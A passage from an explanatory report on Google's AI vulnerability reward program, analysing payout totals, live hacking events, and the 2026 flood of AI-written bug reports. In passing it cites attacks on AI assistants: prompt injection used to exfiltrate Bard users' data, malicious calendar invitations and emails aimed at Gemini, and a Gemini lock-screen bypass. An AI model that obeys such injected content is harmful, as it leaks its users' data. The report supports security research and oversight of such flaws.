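If so, the low ceiling still affects what people choose to study. A precise reconstruction could take months of work and many paid queries, with no reward if the copy is inexact. A researcher who needs the income would do better to look for data leaks. The ceiling would hardly influence a thief, who could expect far more than $5,000 for a leading company's unreleased model. But it gives honest researchers little reason to find the weakness first, so Google has to rely mainly on its own staff and on researchers with other motives,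 such as academics who want to publish.

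## What Google has paid and what the figures show

Google paid more than $890,000 for flaws in its AI products in 2025, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid across all its bounty programs that year. Including earlier rewards, the total since 2023 is roughly $1 million, but this is an estimate because Google's published figures cover different periods and some overlap.

### The published totals

Google reported in its review of 2024 that it had received over 150 reports in the first year of AI bounties and paid over $55,000 for them. About 25 of the reports, or one in six, led to "key improvements", a term Google did not define. Google also held a bugSWAT, one of its invitation-only live hacking events, for products built on language models. Researchers there filed 35 reports and earned more than $87,000, which was more than Google had paid for the year of ordinary reports.

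The sums grew quickly after that. An AI bugSWAT event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced over 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's March 2026 review of 2025 (Google, 2026).

| What the figure covers | Reports | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First year of AI bounties, from October 2023 | Over 150 | Over $55,000 |
| Live event on language-model products | 35 | Over $87,000 |
| AI bugSWAT in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 |
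| AI rewards announced at the launch, 6 October 2025 | – | Over $430,000 |
| All AI rewards in 2025 | – | Over $890,000 |

Google's total payouts rose by about 45% between 2024 and 2025, from $11.8 million to $17.1 million. AI rewards rose at least sixfold, even if the entire first live event is counted toward 2024. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $482,000 in 2025 for abuse issues unrelated to AI, and AI rewards that year were nearly double that. But AI is still a small part of Google's bounties. The Chrome, Cloud and Android programs each paid more than three times as much.

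### The $430,000 announced at the launch

When the AI VRP opened, Google said that researchers had earned over $430,000 for AI flaws since it created the Abuse VRP, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. That period includes both the first year of AI bounties and the Tokyo event, which together come to more than the announced total:

$55,000 + $400,000 = $455,000

Adding the $87,000 from the earlier live event makes $542,000. Google rounds its figures down, but it would be unlikely to describe $542,000 as "over $430,000", so the launch figure cannot include every live-event reward.

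One possible explanation is that Google left out live events altogether, but this seems unlikely given the 2025 total. Google would have had to pay about $375,000 for ordinary reports between the first-year count and the launch. Of the $890,000 paid in 2025, over $400,000 came from the Tokyo event and at least $350,000 from the new program, so all other AI rewards that year came to about $140,000 at most. This assumes that the annual total includes Tokyo, which seems likely.

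More plausibly, Google counted only the rewards that the Abuse VRP itself paid. Researchers attacking an AI product may also find an ordinary web flaw, which the main program would pay for. If that happened in Tokyo, some of the event's rewards would be missing from the Abuse VRP's total.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. Google described the rewards from a later event as the total "to date", which suggests that it keeps paying for some reports after an event ends, so the Tokyo total may have been lower when Google prepared the launch announcement. The earlier live event may have taken place before Google adopted its AI criteria in October 2023, since one of its findings concerned Bard, the chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in February 2024. But that would account only for the missing $87,000, and the first sum would still be $25,000 too high.

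The estimate of roughly $1 million is the sum of $55,000 from the first year, $87,000 from the first live event and $890,000 from 2025. It does not use the launch figure.

### What the new program paid by the end of 2025

News outlets disagree about how much of the $890,000 came from the AI VRP. heise online gives $390,000, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. One figure is presumably wrong, but the main version of Google's review contains neither.

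The new program almost certainly did not pay all of the $890,000 that SecurityWeek attributes to it. Nearly half of that money went to researchers at an event in April, before the program opened in October.

Even $350,000 is a lot for less than three months, given that Google's other AI rewards in 2025, apart from the Tokyo event, came to about $100,000 to $140,000. The clearer rules and higher rewards described earlier may have attracted more reports, or more serious ones.

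The fast start may have other causes. Google held a bugSWAT in Mexico City in October, with AI among its targets, and some of the $566,000 it paid there may have gone through the new program. The launch publicity probably also prompted some researchers to send in findings they already had. Multiplying the first three months' rewards by four would therefore be a poor way to estimate a year's total.

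The total is also a poor guide to how many flaws researchers found. At the maximum reward of $30,000 each, $350,000 would cover only 11 findings. If all the findings were abuse issues, which earn up to $5,000 each, there would have been at least 70.

### What researchers found at live events

Google held four bugSWATs in 2025, including the one in Tokyo. Together they account for about 17% of the year's payouts.

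| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo (AI), April | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale (Cloud), June | 130 | $1.6 million | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Mexico City (AI, Android, Cloud and others), October | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

The average reward per report in Tokyo was about 15 times the roughly $370 that Google paid per AI report in the first year. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 150 first-year reports may include many that Google rejected, while heise online describes the 70 from Tokyo as valid. Google also chooses whom to invite to these events, so participants are likely to be better at finding flaws than the average person who uses the online form.

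Still, a single event produced nearly half as many reports as the first year of ordinary reporting. Skilled people with a reason to look could evidently find many flaws in Google's AI products.

Google named two pieces of work from its first live event on language models. *Hacking Google Bard - From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* showed how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract a Bard user's data. *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* earned more than half of the event's rewards, if all of that money came from the event.

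More recently, researchers found logic errors in Gemini on Android phones that let someone bypass the lock screen, according to heise online. SecurityWeek confirms that Google paid for weaknesses in Gemini on Android, but neither outlet gives the amount. Both discuss these flaws as part of the Android program, so it is unclear whether the reward counts toward the $890,000. Other programs' totals may include some of what Google spends on AI flaws.

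### AI-written reports in 2026

Google's bounties faced a different problem in 2026, as language models made it easy to produce large numbers of plausible reports. The open-source program was badly affected. Keverenge reports that reviewers received hallucinated bugs as well as real coding mistakes that an attacker could never reach. In March, Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain flaws in less important projects.

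Google then revised its Chrome and Android rewards in the spring. The base reward for a memory bug in Chrome is now $500, with multipliers for bugs that attackers can reach or exploit more easily, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Researchers noted that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous level. Google also withdrew bonuses it had introduced for certain Chrome bugs a year earlier. On Android, it raised the rewards for the most difficult attacks and cut some others.

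*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google said it expected its total payouts to rise in 2026 despite the cuts. This is plausible if researchers using AI find many more genuine bugs, even with lower rewards per bug.

The Chrome team also now prefers short reports containing little more than a way to reproduce the bug, because AI can easily produce long write-ups and Google's own tools can explain bugs and suggest fixes. This raises a question about the AI VRP's quality bonus, since a language model can now write much of the analysis that earned the main program's top multiplier in early 2025. Google's Android program, however, now strongly encourages researchers to include patches.

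Automated research can also be worth paying for. In June 2026, a researcher known as Brutecat claimed to have earned more than $500,000 from Google in under three months with an AI-assisted system. The system mapped and tested more than 1,500 of the interfaces that programs use to communicate with Google's services. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) reports that Google has not confirmed the total. If the claim is accurate, Brutecat earned more in that time than the AI VRP paid all researchers in its first three months.

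Despite the stricter rules, Google paused its open-source program on 1 October. The pause covers flaws in products such as the programming language Go. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google will still process reports it received before that date. It also continues to accept reports about the software supply chain, such as ways of tampering with code before it reaches users. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not committed to reopening the program then.

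The program was still small in 2025, when it received 192 reports and rewarded 62 of them, according to heise online. Reviewers had to read about three reports for each one that earned money. A large number of mostly invalid reports makes that ratio much worse, and volunteers who maintain open-source projects have to read some of them.

Google does not appear to have announced any change to the AI VRP in 2026. The program may be less exposed than the open-source program to bug reports generated with language models. Anyone can ask a language model to find bugs in a public code repository, but the code behind Gemini is private, so a researcher has to attack the running product and show what happened. But a language model can write hundreds of malicious calendar invitations, and judging them could be slow because Gemini's responses vary. Researchers diverted from the open-source program could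 add to that work.

### What payouts cannot measure

A rise in payouts can mean that a product has more flaws, more people are looking, or Google is paying more for each flaw. A fall is just as ambiguous. Android reports fell by 8% in 2024, while the number of critical and high-severity flaws rose by 2%. Google presented this as a success because researchers said Android had become harder to attack. It also presented its record payouts in 2025 as evidence of how valuable outside researchers are. Both interpretations may be correct, but if Google can treat either a rise or a fall as good news, the totals alone are weak evidence that its products are getting safer.

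PageBreak, one of Google's AI agents, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web applications, according to Keverenge. Google doesn't pay a bounty for a flaw that its own software finds first, so better internal testing could reduce payouts while improving security.

Payouts also don't show how many flaws remain. The rate at which researchers independently report the same flaw would be more informative. If most new reports described flaws Google already knew about, few easy ones would probably be left. If duplicates were rare, many more could remain. Google does not give this rate in the main versions of its 2024 and 2025 reviews. Even if few flaws remained, that count would soon be out of date because Google keeps adding AI features and changing the models behind them.

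Payout figures also don't measure how long Google takes to fix a flaw. A quick reward, like the one Tenable received, does not guarantee a quick fix. SafeBreach waited almost three months for Google to confirm that it had mitigated the second round of calendar-invitation attacks. The surge in AI-discovered flaws could lengthen such delays. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says that Google is "completely overwhelmed" and that this is affecting how it handles Android fixes.

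The benefit of each fix is even harder to measure. A fix that stops a malicious email from leaking an inbox may protect millions of people if criminals were about to use the technique, or hardly anyone if a slightly different email still works. Google's statement that one early AI report in six led to key improvements is more useful than a dollar total because it at least describes the effect on the products. The main version of Google's 2025 review has no equivalent figure for AI.
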